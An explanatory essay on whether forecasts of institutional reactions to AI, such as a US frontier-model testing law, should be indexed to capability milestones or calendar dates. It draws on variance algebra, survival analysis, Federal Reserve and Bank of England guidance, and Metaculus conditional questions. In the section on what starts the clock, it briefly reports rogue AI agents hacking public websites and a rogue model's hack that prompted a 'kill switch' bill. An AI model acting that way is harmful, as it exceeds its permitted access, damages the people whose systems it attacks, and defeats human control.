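# Forecasting how institutions react to AI: capability milestones versus calendar dates

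## What is a milestone-indexed forecast?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often concern how people and institutions will react to it, such as whether a legislature will pass a law, a company will guard its models more closely, or the public will grow more worried. A calendar-indexed forecast, such as "a licensing law by the end of 2027", gives the probability that a reaction happens by a fixed date. A milestone-indexed forecast, such as "a licensing law within twelve months of the first AI that can do X", gives the probability that the reaction happens within a set time after a capability milestone, whenever the milestone comes. A capability milestone is something specific an AI system can do, or a score it reaches, defined precisely enough for outsiders to tell whether it has happened. The time between the milestone and the reaction is the reaction lag.

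### One law, three questions

Take a US federal law that requires government tests before a company releases a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models of its time. In early December 2026 the United States had no such law, though Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious frontier AI bills on the table. For the milestone, take a public report by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that one of its models has crossed an alert threshold for machine-learning research and development. The company uses these thresholds to watch for models that could automate AI research or greatly speed it up. A forecaster can now ask three different things:

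- Will the United States enact the law by December 31, 2028?
- If Google DeepMind reports a crossing by December 31, 2027, will the United States enact the law by December 31, 2028?
- Will the United States enact the law within twelve months of Google DeepMind's first report of a crossing, whenever that report comes?

An answer to the calendar-indexed question combines several judgments in one number. One forecaster might say 30% because she expects the crossing soon and thinks Congress will be slow to act. Another might say 30% because he expects the crossing in the 2030s and thinks an unrelated scandal could push a law through before then. Someone who saw only the two numbers couldn't tell that the forecasters disagree about when the crossing will happen and what could lead to a law.

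The question with two dates is the usual compromise on forecasting platforms, the websites where people post and score predictions, because it gives the platform a date for closing the question. The condition (a report by the end of 2027) is the parent question, and the outcome under that condition (the law by the end of 2028) is the child question. Platforms often add a second question for the case where no report comes, and the two forecasts together make a conditional pair. Once it is clear which condition came true, the platform scores that branch and annuls the other, meaning it cancels it without a score. This can waste a lot of forecasting work. In October 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch put the chance of a reported crossing before the end of 2027 at roughly 31%, so on that estimate the branch that assumes the milestone has about a 70% chance of being annulled.

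The condition removes doubt about whether the crossing happens by the end of 2027, but a careful forecaster still has to guess when the milestone will arrive, because the timing affects how long Congress has to act. Congress has almost two years if the report comes in January 2027, but only one if it comes in late December.

Only the milestone-indexed question always gives Congress twelve months to act after the crossing. But the forecaster no longer knows which Congress it will be, because the crossing might come in 2027 or in 2035, under another president and another majority. If the crossing never comes, the question never closes. To estimate whether the law will exist by 2028, the reader also needs a forecast of the milestone's date. Finally, the question's writer needs to specify whether a law passed before any crossing counts as yes, counts as no, or annuls the question.

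Forecasts in one form can still be used to revise forecasts in another. In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, Molly (2025) gives the example of an expert who starts by giving some outcome a 10% chance. The expert then estimates how likely a related event is, and how likely the outcome would be with and without it. Weighting the two conditional estimates by the chance of each case gives 13%. The expert has learned no new facts, so the change comes entirely from breaking the question into parts.

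### Three kinds of reaction

The testing law is an example of regulation, the reaction that forecasters ask about most readily because a law leaves a dated public record.

A forecast can also be about company security. It might say that if a company's model becomes able to give a novice real help with a biological weapon, the company will move the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run) to more heavily guarded machines within three months. Many AI companies have published promises of this sort in frontier safety policies, which state the safeguards a company will apply once its models reach specified capabilities. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, traces the approach to early 2023 and to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The developer identifies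 which capabilities it would be unprepared to handle and secure today if they appeared in its models. These become thresholds, and crossing one triggers a requirement for stronger security or other safeguards. Such a policy is already in milestone-indexed form, so the forecaster only has to estimate whether the company will keep to it, and how quickly.

For public opinion, an example is a ten-percentage-point rise, within six months of a milestone, in the share of US adults who tell the same pollster that AI is developing too fast. Hashim and colleagues' newsletter, *Transformer*, published a poll in the first week of December 2026 in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. That poll measured opinion at one moment, so without an earlier round of the same question, we can't tell whether a milestone changed opinion.

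### Probability, resolution and the Brier score

About one in five of the events to which a forecaster gives a 20% probability should happen. A single such event happening doesn't make the forecast wrong, so only a series of forecasts can show whether the forecaster is any good. To score the series, someone has to make a ruling, called the resolution, on how each question turned out, using criteria written in advance.

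Writing the criteria is harder than it sounds, even for the testing law. The criteria must include the word "federal" because California, New York and Illinois have already enacted frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. They must also include the word "law" to exclude voluntary measures. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The accord that six companies signed on September 29 also consists of voluntary commitments, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*.

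The bills in Congress differ in ways that a forecast question's wording has to account for. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release but rely on independent verification organizations for the testing, so the question's writer has to decide beforehand whether that counts as "government tests." An older Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they take part in a federal testing program, with a fine of at least $1 million a day, but its text does not make deployment depend on passing a test or even finishing one. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, so "enacted by" and "in force by" questions would have very different answers.

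Once the questions have resolved, the commonest measure of accuracy is the Brier score: the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster answers three questions:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress passes the testing law | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
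| The company upgrades its security | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| The poll rises ten points | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |

The squared gaps sum to 0.94, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.31. Someone who answered 50% to every question would have beaten her with a score of 0.25, because squaring makes one confident miss add a lot to the score. If the platform had annulled the poll question, her score on the other two would have been 0.065. Molly calls Brier scores bad and points readers to arguments for logarithmic scores, which penalize confident errors more heavily, but concedes that the two often differ little in practice.

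### Which moment starts the clock?

The phrase "within twelve months of the milestone" is ambiguous because the milestone could be any of four events: a company develops the capability, the company discloses it, officials notice it, or it causes an incident. These events can be months apart, and some may happen in a different order or not at all.

The most direct starting point is when a capability first exists, but this is also the hardest for outsiders to observe. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders about unreleased models, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do" (ARI, 2026). If that is right, only company staff know when the forecast's clock starts, and even they may not be sure.

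Disclosure is easier to date, so the example above uses a report. FutureSearch's 31% is likewise the chance of a *reported* crossing, and its forecast is based on the public model card for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, which lists both relevant capability levels as not reached. But a company chooses when to disclose and in what words. FutureSearch gave 43% for another milestone, which requires a system that its developer describes as "autonomous", largely because it was unclear whether one announcement met the definition.

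Official notice leaves traces such as hearings, letters and bills, but it seldom has a clear starting point. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, with a preamble about "rapidly advancing artificial intelligence capabilities". A year later they pressed congressional leaders for a vote, citing swarms of rogue AI agents that had hacked public websites (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). If Congress had passed the bill in December 2026, the lag would have been about fifteen months measured from the bill's introduction, but only a few months measured from the incidents.

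An incident is the most visible of the four. In July 2026, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, and Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, links its timing to a hack by a rogue model. When Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released their outline of the SAFE AI Act in November, Beyer also cited recent incidents and expert warnings, in a statement that the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs published as *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Forecasters call an alarming incident short of catastrophe a warning shot, but a capability can exist for years without causing one. Still, Solender observes that crises are now the most common occasion for the parties in Congress to cooperate, and a forecaster who agrees may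 prefer to measure time from an incident.

The choice of starting event can determine how a forecast resolves. For example, a model might gain some capability on March 1, 2027. Its developer announces this on June 1, a Senate committee takes it up on September 1, the model causes an incident on December 1, and Congress passes the testing law on May 15, 2028. A forecast that the law will pass "within twelve months" resolves no if the count starts when the capability first exists, fourteen and a half months before passage, but yes if it starts at disclosure, eleven and a half months before. The lag is eight and a half months from official notice and five and a half from the incident.

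### Why people disagree about the form

One argument for milestones is the poor record of dates. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, tracks a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Three months after the group published its forecasting model, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028. Any forecast of a law "by 2029" that relied on the old date needed revision. A forecast of a law within twelve months of the Automated Coder could stay the same if the forecaster's view of Congress had not changed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts about AI that would match people across most tasks, declines to give a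 definitive timeline on the ground that such precision would mislead. The review also warns that demonstrating a capability, deploying it and transforming society may happen on different timelines, so milestone forecasts need care too.

Critics of milestone-indexed forecasts reply that institutions act on calendar schedules. In September 2026, although senators of both parties were calling for action, House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after Election Day. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so Congress would have had different majorities and different pending bills if a milestone had arrived in February 2027 instead of November 2026. Once a law passes, much of what follows also depends on fixed deadlines. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up its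 testing program and 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

A law can also contain capability milestones. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026 calls for "heightened review and oversight for systems that exhibit dangerous capabilities", as quoted in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Congress would pass such a law on its own schedule, but the stricter oversight would apply to a system only once it exhibited dangerous capabilities.

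A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog takes the calendar argument furthest, roughly estimating that an enforceable US rule takes four to six years from the start of the process. An agency needs its own appropriation, then staff, then a notice-and-comment cycle of 12 to 24 months, and at least one election would occur along the way. A process that began in December 2026 would finish between the end of 2030 and the end of 2032. If the Automated Coder arrived in June 2028, the date the commenter takes from the project's own model, the chance of an enforceable rule within twelve months would be close to nil, however alarmed Congress was. If the same milestone slipped to 2032, the rule might be ready in time. The probability of a rule within twelve months of the milestone would then depend on the milestone's date, which a milestone-indexed forecast is meant to let forecasters ignore.

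## When is a milestone a better clock than the calendar?

A forecaster can ignore the milestone's date only if the reaction lag doesn't depend on it. To see how much dependence is too much, let T be the date of the milestone, L the reaction lag and R the date of the reaction, so that R = T + L. A calendar-indexed forecast is about R, and a milestone-indexed forecast is about L. To keep the algebra simple, the first few examples assume that the reaction cannot come before the milestone.

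### Adding the lag to the milestone date

Take the US testing law and ask whether Congress will pass it by the end of 2029. For each possible milestone date, the forecaster multiplies the chance that the milestone comes then by the chance that Congress acts in the time left. The sum of these products is the calendar-indexed forecast:

P(R ≤ t) = Σ P(T = s) × P(L ≤ t − s | T = s)

Here t is the deadline, s runs over the possible milestone dates, and the vertical bar means "given that". With invented numbers, the sum works out as follows:

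| Milestone date | Chance of this date | Time left for Congress | Chance the law fits | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | 30% | 30 months | 60% | 18% |
| Mid-2028 | 30% | 18 months | 40% | 12% |
| Mid-2029 | 20% | 6 months | 10% | 2% |
| After 2029, or never | 20% | None | 0% | 0% |

The total is 32%. Suppose the forecaster sees a new model, decides that AI is moving faster than she thought, and changes the second column to 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. The total rises to 45%, although she has learned nothing about Congress. Her forecast of a 40% chance of a law within 18 months of the milestone does not change.

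The same split applies to uncertainty about dates. The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. For the reaction date,

Var(R) = Var(T) + Var(L) + 2Cov(T, L)

Var(T) is the uncertainty about when AI will reach the milestone, and Var(L) is the uncertainty about how long the institution will then take to react. The covariance, Cov(T, L), measures whether the milestone date and the lag move together. It is positive if later milestones tend to be followed by longer lags, perhaps because slow progress gives people time to get used to AI. It is negative if later milestones tend to be followed by shorter lags, perhaps because legislators have used the extra years to draft and debate a bill. If the milestone date doesn't help predict the lag, the covariance is zero.

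Suppose the milestone date and the lag from milestone to reaction are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of three years and one year. The variance of the reaction date is then 9 + 1 = 10, so its standard deviation is about 3.2 years. The lag is much easier to predict than the reaction date, because nine-tenths of the variance in the reaction date comes from uncertainty about when AI will reach the milestone.

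More generally, the lag has the smaller variance whenever Var(T) + 2Cov(T, L) is above zero. Dividing by Var(T) gives a rule of thumb. Let b be the average change in the lag, in years, for each year that the milestone slips. The milestone is the better clock if b is above −½, and the calendar is better if b is below −½. For example, a forecaster should count from the milestone if a one-year slip would shorten the lag by two months, but use calendar dates if it would shorten the lag by ten months.

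The rule applies only to cases in which the milestone comes, because the date of a milestone that may never come has no ordinary variance. Variance also describes the whole spread of possible lags, whereas a forecast question usually covers one window, such as twelve months. The choice between the two forms matters because forecasters normally have to give a single number, but a forecaster who could give a separate lag forecast for every possible milestone date could convert one form into the other and would lose nothing by using either.

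### Two forecasters who both say 24%

Two forecasters can give the same probability that Congress will pass a law by a deadline, yet disagree widely about both the AI milestone and Congress's response to it. Forecaster A thinks the milestone has an 80% chance of arriving in time to matter, and that Congress would then have a 30% chance of passing the law by the deadline. Forecaster B puts those chances at 30% and 80%. If the law can come only after the milestone, both multiply 0.8 by 0.3 and answer 24%.

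They would keep posting the same number until the milestone arrived, when A would move to 30% and B to 80%. If it failed to arrive, both would drop to zero. A should therefore watch for a delay, because arrival would raise A's forecast by only six points. Arrival matters much more for B, whose forecast would rise by 56 points.

Scoring the calendar-indexed forecasts doesn't distinguish A from B, because each gets a Brier score of about 0.06 if there is no law and 0.58 if there is one. Asking separately whether the milestone will arrive and whether the law will follow it works much better. If the milestone arrives and Congress then passes no law, A scores 0.04 on the milestone and 0.09 on the law, while B scores 0.49 and 0.64, so A was closer on both. If Congress passes the law instead, A scores 0.49 on the law and B scores 0.04, which suggests that A was better at forecasting AI and B was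 better at forecasting Congress.

Forecasters do disagree about both AI's pace and its effects, so this is a practical problem for anyone who averages their answers. A's and B's forecasts average 55% for the milestone and 55% for the law after it. Multiplying those averages gives about 30%, which neither forecaster accepts. A reader who wants the group's forecast for a calendar date has to multiply each forecaster's two probabilities first, then average the products.

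### When the reaction waits for a date

Suppose instead that the present Congress will never pass the law, but the one elected in November 2028 will pass it in March 2029 if the milestone has arrived by then. A forecaster who is sure that the milestone will arrive in time can predict the date of the law exactly. But the lag between the milestone and the law is 24 months if the milestone comes in March 2027, 15 months if it comes in December 2027 and six months if it comes in September 2028.

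Whether a law passes "within twelve months of the milestone" now depends only on whether the milestone comes after March 2028. If the forecaster thinks that is as likely as not, she must answer 50%, even though she knows exactly what Congress will do. Var(L) equals Var(T) and the covariance is −Var(T), so the three terms cancel and Var(R) is zero. Each year of delay in the milestone shortens the lag by a year, so b is −1.

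Real political calendars repeat, which changes the answer. Suppose Congress acts only at the start of a two-year term, and always at the first such opportunity after the milestone. If the milestone is certain to fall within one particular term, the calendar is the better clock, for the reason just given. But if the milestone is equally likely to fall at any time in the next six years, the milestone is the better clock. The law could then come at any of three dates, two years apart, so the standard deviation of its date is about 20 months. The lag from milestone to law is at most 24 months, and its standard deviation is about seven months.

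How strongly an electoral cycle supports using calendar dates therefore depends on how long the cycle is compared with the uncertainty about when the milestone will arrive. Someone who expects the milestone next year, give or take a few months, has good reason to look closely at the congressional timetable, but less reason if they think it could come at any time between 2027 and 2040.

### Two clocks running at once

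So far the law has been impossible without the milestone. In practice Congress could also pass it because of a scandal, a change of leadership or an incident involving a weaker system. A simple way to allow for this is to give the law a background rate, which applies from today, and an extra rate, which begins at the milestone. Call them λ₀ and λ₁. If the milestone comes at time s, before the deadline t, the chance of a law by the deadline is

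P(R ≤ t | T = s) = 1 − exp(−λ₀t − λ₁(t − s))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the milestone has not come by the deadline, the term with λ₁ disappears. A rate of 0.05 a year gives roughly a 5% chance of a law in any one year, and at higher rates the yearly chance falls somewhat below the rate.

Two very different views of Congress can give the same milestone-indexed forecast:

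| | Background rate 0.05, extra rate 0.40 | Background rate 0.40, extra rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Law within 12 months of the milestone, if none before | 36% | 36% |
| Law in any 12 months without the milestone | 5% | 33% |
| Law within 3 years, milestone after 1 year | 61% | 73% |
| Law within 3 years, no milestone | 14% | 70% |

On the second view, Congress is likely to pass the law soon anyway, so a forecast based on calendar dates can almost ignore the milestone. On the first view, ignoring it would be badly wrong. A reader cannot tell from the 36% alone which view the forecaster holds, so a second forecast is needed for an ordinary year without the milestone. Even a large gap between the two forecasts would not prove that the milestone caused the law, since something else might have raised the chance of passage at the same time.

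The model assumes the extra rate stays constant, but alarm can fade. Suppose the extra rate starts at 0.40 and halves every year. Leaving the background rate aside, the chance that the milestone leads to a law is about 25% in the first year and 35% over two years, and it never exceeds 44%. If alarm in Congress fades this way, extending a question's window from two years to ten adds little.

Adding the two rates implies that a milestone reached on the first day of a recess raises the chance of a law that same week. If we multiply instead, the milestone makes Congress nine times as likely to act in any week when it could act at all, but the chance during a recess stays at zero. Multiplying seems to describe a legislature better, because it has to be in session to vote. Adding may suit a company better, because its executives can order a security upgrade on any day.

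### How statisticians choose a time scale

Engineers face a similar choice in predicting when a machine will fail. Duchesne and Lawless (2000), in *Alternative time scales and failure time models*, ask whether an aircraft's age, flight hours or landings, or some combination of them, makes a good measure of time. Farewell and Cox (1979), in *A Note on Multiple Time Scales in Life Testing*, had looked for a single scale that would explain the pattern of failures simply, one that "accounts for as much of the variation as possible, in some sense".

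*Multiple Time Scales in Survival Analysis* (Duchesne, 1999) describes a medical study in which each woman has two clocks, her age and the time since the birth of her first child. The second clock is the first minus her age at that birth, which differs from woman to woman. In the same way, the time since a milestone is the calendar date minus the milestone's date. In both cases, the question is which clock better predicts an event, such as an illness in the study or a law in the forecast.

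Duchesne defines a time scale as ideal if any two machines with the same age on that scale have the same chance of having survived, whatever their histories of use. For a law, the milestone clock would be ideal if Congress were equally likely to have acted within eighteen months after the milestone whether the milestone came in 2027 or 2035. The calendar would be ideal if the chance of a law by 2030 were the same whenever the milestone came.

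In the two-clock model neither of these holds, but a mixture of the two clocks is ideal. With a background rate of 0.05 and an extra rate of 0.40, each year after the milestone counts for as much as nine years before it. Ten years without the milestone and two years with the milestone halfway through both come to ten units, and both give a 39% chance of a law. Duchesne proves that an ideal scale always exists. This is of limited help to a forecaster, because the proof constructs the scale from the rates, which the forecaster is trying to estimate.

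When engineers have data on past failures, a more practical method is to choose the scale on which the failure times have the smallest standard deviation relative to their mean. Duchesne credits this criterion, called least relative spread, to Kordonsky and Gertsbakh. Engineers divide by the mean because they cannot directly compare a spread of 500 landings with a spread of 800 flight hours.

The criterion can mislead a forecaster who measures both clocks in months. Suppose four countries each passed a testing law. The laws passed 30, 36, 36 and 42 months after the first bill, and 2, 6, 6 and 10 months after the milestone.

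| Clock starts at | Mean | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bill | 36 months | 4.2 months | 12% |
| Milestone | 6 months | 2.8 months | 47% |

Variance is a better guide than relative spread for choosing the starting point, because forecast questions have deadlines in months. The time to the law varies by fewer months when measured from the milestone than from the first bill. Relative spread is much smaller when measured from the first bill, but starting any clock earlier lowers relative spread by raising the mean.

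Duchesne objects more generally that small relative spread has no obvious connection to an ideal scale. He does prove that the criterion identifies an ideal scale in one family of models, where the scale is the product of one part that depends on elapsed time and another that depends on the pattern of use. This family includes cars that each build up mileage at their own steady rate. A clock that starts only at a milestone can't be written as such a product, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

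He also assumes that the second clock is external, meaning that the failure process doesn't affect it. A car's mileage fits this assumption, but an AI milestone might not. Debate over a law could make companies more cautious and delay the milestone that was supposed to prompt the law. A forecaster who treats T as external would miss this effect.

### The Federal Reserve moves from dates to thresholds

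Central banks have used both milestones and calendar dates to forecast their own decisions. After the 2008 financial crisis, many cut interest rates almost to zero and hoped to help the economy further by telling people how long rates would stay there, which economists call forward guidance. Here the reaction is the first rise in interest rates, and the milestone is a fall in unemployment to a stated level.

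The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, initially tied its interest-rate guidance to dates. In December 2011, it said it expected conditions to warrant exceptionally low rates "at least through mid-2013" (Federal Reserve, 2011). Officials had first given that date in August, and they later moved it to late 2014 and then to mid-2015, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed to tie interest rate to job gains*. After each move, anyone with a calendar-based forecast had to redo it.

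In December 2012 the Federal Reserve (2012) replaced the date in its interest-rate guidance with thresholds. It expected to keep rates exceptionally low at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5%, officials projected inflation of no more than 2.5% one to two years ahead, and the public's longer-term inflation expectations remained stable.

On the day the Federal Reserve replaced its date with a threshold, its chairman, Ben Bernanke, said that both pointed to a first interest rate rise in 2015. In the Fed's projections from the same meeting, 13 of 19 officials also put the first rise in 2015.

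Unemployment fell below 6.5% in 2014, and officials took the threshold out of their guidance instead of raising rates. They first raised rates in December 2015. The date most officials had in mind in 2012 was right, while an investor who expected a rise as soon as unemployment fell below 6.5% would have been more than a year early.

That investor would have misread the guidance, though. Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can more public information raise uncertainty?* that "at least as long as" is technically an inequality. The Federal Reserve had given a minimum lag of zero, and it kept to that. It had not given a maximum, which a milestone-indexed forecast needs.

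### The Bank of England's 7% threshold

In August 2013 the Bank of England considered tying its forward guidance to a date or a threshold, and chose a threshold. Its reasons, given in *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013), are much the same as the arguments for indexing AI forecasts to milestones. A date is simple to interpret, but almost any change in the economy would make it wrong, and it doesn't show how officials would respond to surprises. If officials changed the date, the public might think the Bank had broken a promise. With a threshold, people can update their own expectations as news comes in.

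The Bank's policymakers also saw drawbacks. The public would have to know the current unemployment rate and roughly where it was heading. A single indicator could mislead, since unemployment falls when discouraged people stop looking for work, even if no one has found a job.

The policymakers committed not to raise rates from 0.5% at least until unemployment had fallen to 7%. Three "knockouts" could end the commitment early: a forecast of inflation at or above 2.5% in 18 to 24 months, a loss of public confidence that inflation would stay under control, or a threat to financial stability that regulators could not contain by other means. In the two-clock model, the knockouts correspond to a background rate of action before the milestone. The policymakers also stressed that 7% was a threshold and not a trigger for raising rates. In a letter to the finance minister, the Bank's governor, Carney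 (2013), called it merely a "way station" at which they would reassess the economy.

In his letter, Carney put the chance of unemployment falling to 7% by the third quarter of 2016 at about even. City A.M.'s *Bank of England upgrades growth forecast* reported that by November 2013 the Bank had brought its forecast forward by 18 months, but gave only a two-in-five chance of reaching the threshold by the end of 2014. Unemployment fell below 7% in early 2014, about two and a half years ahead of the original forecast.

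The Bank of England did not raise rates. In its February *Inflation Report* (2014), its policymakers set out new guidance for the period after the threshold and judged that the economy could recover further before rates rose. They next changed rates in August 2016, with a cut, and first raised them in November 2017, more than three and a half years after unemployment fell below 7%.

The February report has the figures needed to apply the rule of thumb. It cites a Reuters poll in which economists, on average, expected unemployment to reach 7% in the first quarter of 2014, about 18 months earlier than they had previously forecast. They expected the first rate rise in the second quarter of 2015, only six months earlier than before. The expected lag between the two had grown by a year, from about one quarter to five.

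That is eight months of extra lag for every year the milestone came forward, so b is about −0.67. This is below −½, so on this evidence the calendar was the better clock. One revision by one panel is a small sample, and the same economic news moved both dates. Still, an early milestone is the case a milestone-indexed forecast should handle well, and here a longer lag offset most of the early arrival.

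Neither the calendar date nor the lag after the milestone predicted the first rate rise well. In December 2013 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's fiscal watchdog, expected unemployment to fall to 7% in the second quarter of 2015. According to the OBR's *Forward guidance by the Monetary Policy Committee* (2013), this was one quarter before financial markets had fully priced in a first rate rise. A forecaster who used the date implied by those figures would have expected a rise in the third quarter of 2015, nine quarters too early. One who instead waited for unemployment to pass 7% and then added the one-quarter lag would have expected a rise in the second quarter of 2014, 14 quarters too early.

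The threshold failed as a predictor because unemployment was a proxy for what officials cared about, which was spare capacity, or how much more the economy could produce without pushing up inflation. They had assumed productivity would recover along with demand, so unemployment would fall slowly. Instead productivity stayed weak, and companies hired almost half a million more people in the months after the announcement. In February 2014 officials judged that spare capacity worth 1% to 1.5% of GDP remained, so they saw no reason to raise rates yet. An AI milestone based on a benchmark score can fail in the same way if a system reaches the score without gaining the ability that worries officials.

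### Did observers predict better under thresholds?

The outcomes in Washington and London are only two cases, and both banks had told people not to expect an automatic rise. Economists have also studied what forecasters and investors believed while the guidance was in force.

Ehrmann and colleagues compared interest-rate guidance from six central banks, using data up to the end of 2016. They measured disagreement among professional forecasters as the gap between the top and bottom tenths of their forecasts for short-term interest rates three months ahead. Compared with periods of near-zero rates without guidance, guidance tied to a date more than a year and a half away cut this disagreement by about half, and guidance tied to a threshold cut it by about a third. Nearer dates and vague phrases such as "an extended period" had no clear effect.

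They also measured how much two-year government bond yields moved in the two hours around economic news. If investors trust a promise of low rates, a good jobs report should hardly move yields. Thresholds and distant dates each reduced the response by about three quarters. Nearer dates seemed to increase it, but Campbell (2019), in *Comment on “Can more public information raise uncertainty?”*, urges caution in interpreting that result.

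In these figures, distant dates did at least as well as thresholds, which counts against the Bank of England's argument. But most of the evidence on distant dates comes from the United States, and Ehrmann and colleagues acknowledge they cannot fully separate the effect of the form of guidance from that of the country. Officials also moved some of those dates. During 2012 the Federal Reserve kept extending its date, so it stayed roughly 950 days away.

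A date can also carry some of the information that the Bank of England expected only from a threshold. Femia, Friedman and Sack (2013), in *The Effects of Policy Guidance on Perceptions of the Fed's Reaction Function*, found that investors took the Federal Reserve's dates and thresholds as information about how officials would respond to the economy. Investors came to expect officials to wait for lower unemployment, at any given level of inflation, before raising rates.

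The Bank of England was right that thresholds are hard for the public to follow. In surveys between October 2013 and January 2014, about 75% of companies in one sample and 90% in another could pick out the Bank's guidance from a list, compared with only about a fifth of households. Nearly half of the companies said the guidance had made them expect low rates to last longer, compared with 23% of households. Forecasts of AI policy tied to capability milestones may also be hard for non-specialists to follow, since most readers know today's date but few know how close a model is to a given capability.

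None of these studies establishes which form helped people predict policy more accurately. Disagreement and bond movements indicate how confident observers were and how similar their views were, but forecasters can agree closely and all be wrong. The Reuters poll is closer to a test because readers can check its predicted dates against what happened. In early 2014, the economists polled were right, on average, about when unemployment would reach 7%, but their average forecast of when the Bank would raise rates was more than two years too early.

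## How do forecasting platforms ask conditional questions?

The Reuters poll gave economists' average dates for 7% unemployment and for the first rate rise. Those averages don't show what the economists would have expected the Bank of England to do if unemployment had fallen more slowly. Several forecasting platforms now let people answer that kind of question directly.

### Conditional pairs on Metaculus

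Metaculus is a website where people post probabilities without betting money. It combines them into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In the main example Metaculus (2023) used to introduce conditional pairs, the parent question was whether Microsoft's Bing would have a 5% share of the search engine market by March 2024. The child question was whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, would be below $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters put the chance of Alphabet falling below $1 trillion at 56% if Bing reached 5%, and at 44% if it did not.

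To be consistent with both branches, the same forecasters must put the overall chance of a decline for Alphabet between 44% and 56%, whatever chance they give Bing of reaching 5%. If they gave Bing a 10% chance, for example, the chance of a decline would be 0.1 × 56% + 0.9 × 44%, or about 45%.

Suppose that Bing fell short and Alphabet's value dropped anyway. Metaculus would score only the "if no" branch, as it would any other question that resolved yes. Metaculus has its own scoring rules, but under the Brier score, a forecaster who had copied the community's numbers would get 0.31 for the 44% forecast in the "if no" branch and no score for the 56% forecast in the "if yes" branch.

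Metaculus builds each pair from two yes-or-no questions already on the site, and resolves the pair automatically once both have resolved. It also requires each question's text to state the date or period it covers. A pair on the testing law would therefore have fixed dates for both the crossing and the law, so a late crossing would leave Congress less time to act.

Metaculus later allowed the child question to have a number or a date as its answer, although the parent must still be a yes-or-no question. A forecaster can now spread probability over the dates on which Congress might pass the law, once for each branch, instead of giving one probability for 2028. This is more informative, but a reader still can't calculate the reaction lag, because the parent establishes only that the crossing came by the end of 2027, not the exact date.

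Metaculus also ran a tournament of conditional questions, the *Conditional Cup* (2023), from October 2023 to the end of 2024. It added one question a week, for about 60 in all. Forecasters had to answer both branches of each question, or about 120 forecasts each, and Metaculus could score at most half of them. A 14-month contest also needs conditions that are settled quickly, so such a contest is a poor fit for an AI milestone that might be ten years away.

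### Questions that start at a milestone

The closest Metaculus comes to milestone-indexed forecasts is in ordinary questions about a set period after some event. The largest collection of these is *Five Years After AGI*, a series of 33 questions that Metaculus opened in July 2024. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Unless a question specifies otherwise, forecasters are to assume that AGI has not caused human extinction.

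Some of the questions concern institutions. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there be universal basic income?* stood at 25% with 181 forecasters in July 2026, down from 35% with 94 forecasters in a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March. In late 2025, 59 forecasters gave 6% on *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024). Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, how much democracy will there be?* (2024) had 31 forecasters in its first year.

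In October 2026, Metaculus showed a 1% chance, from 41 forecasters, that a windfall clause would have come into effect five years after AGI. Under such a clause, an AI company promises to share extraordinary profits with the public. About 1,900 people had forecast when the first general AI system would arrive, far more than had forecast this institutional response to it.

In *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, the post that announced the series, the organizer recommends mostly deferring to the community prediction on short-term geopolitical questions. For some long-term questions, the organizer thinks readers should look at the forecasters' reasoning before giving the prediction much weight, because forecasters have less of a track record over long periods.

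These questions also depend on calendar dates because they have closing dates. The questions about military power and democracy both close on January 1, 2036. As of October 2026, Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system was November 8, 2030, so a five-year period starting then would end less than two months before the questions close. If the series uses the same definition of AGI, forecasters think it almost as likely as not that the five years will not have ended by January 2036. Metaculus treats its listed resolution dates as approximate, so it could wait longer before resolving the questions.

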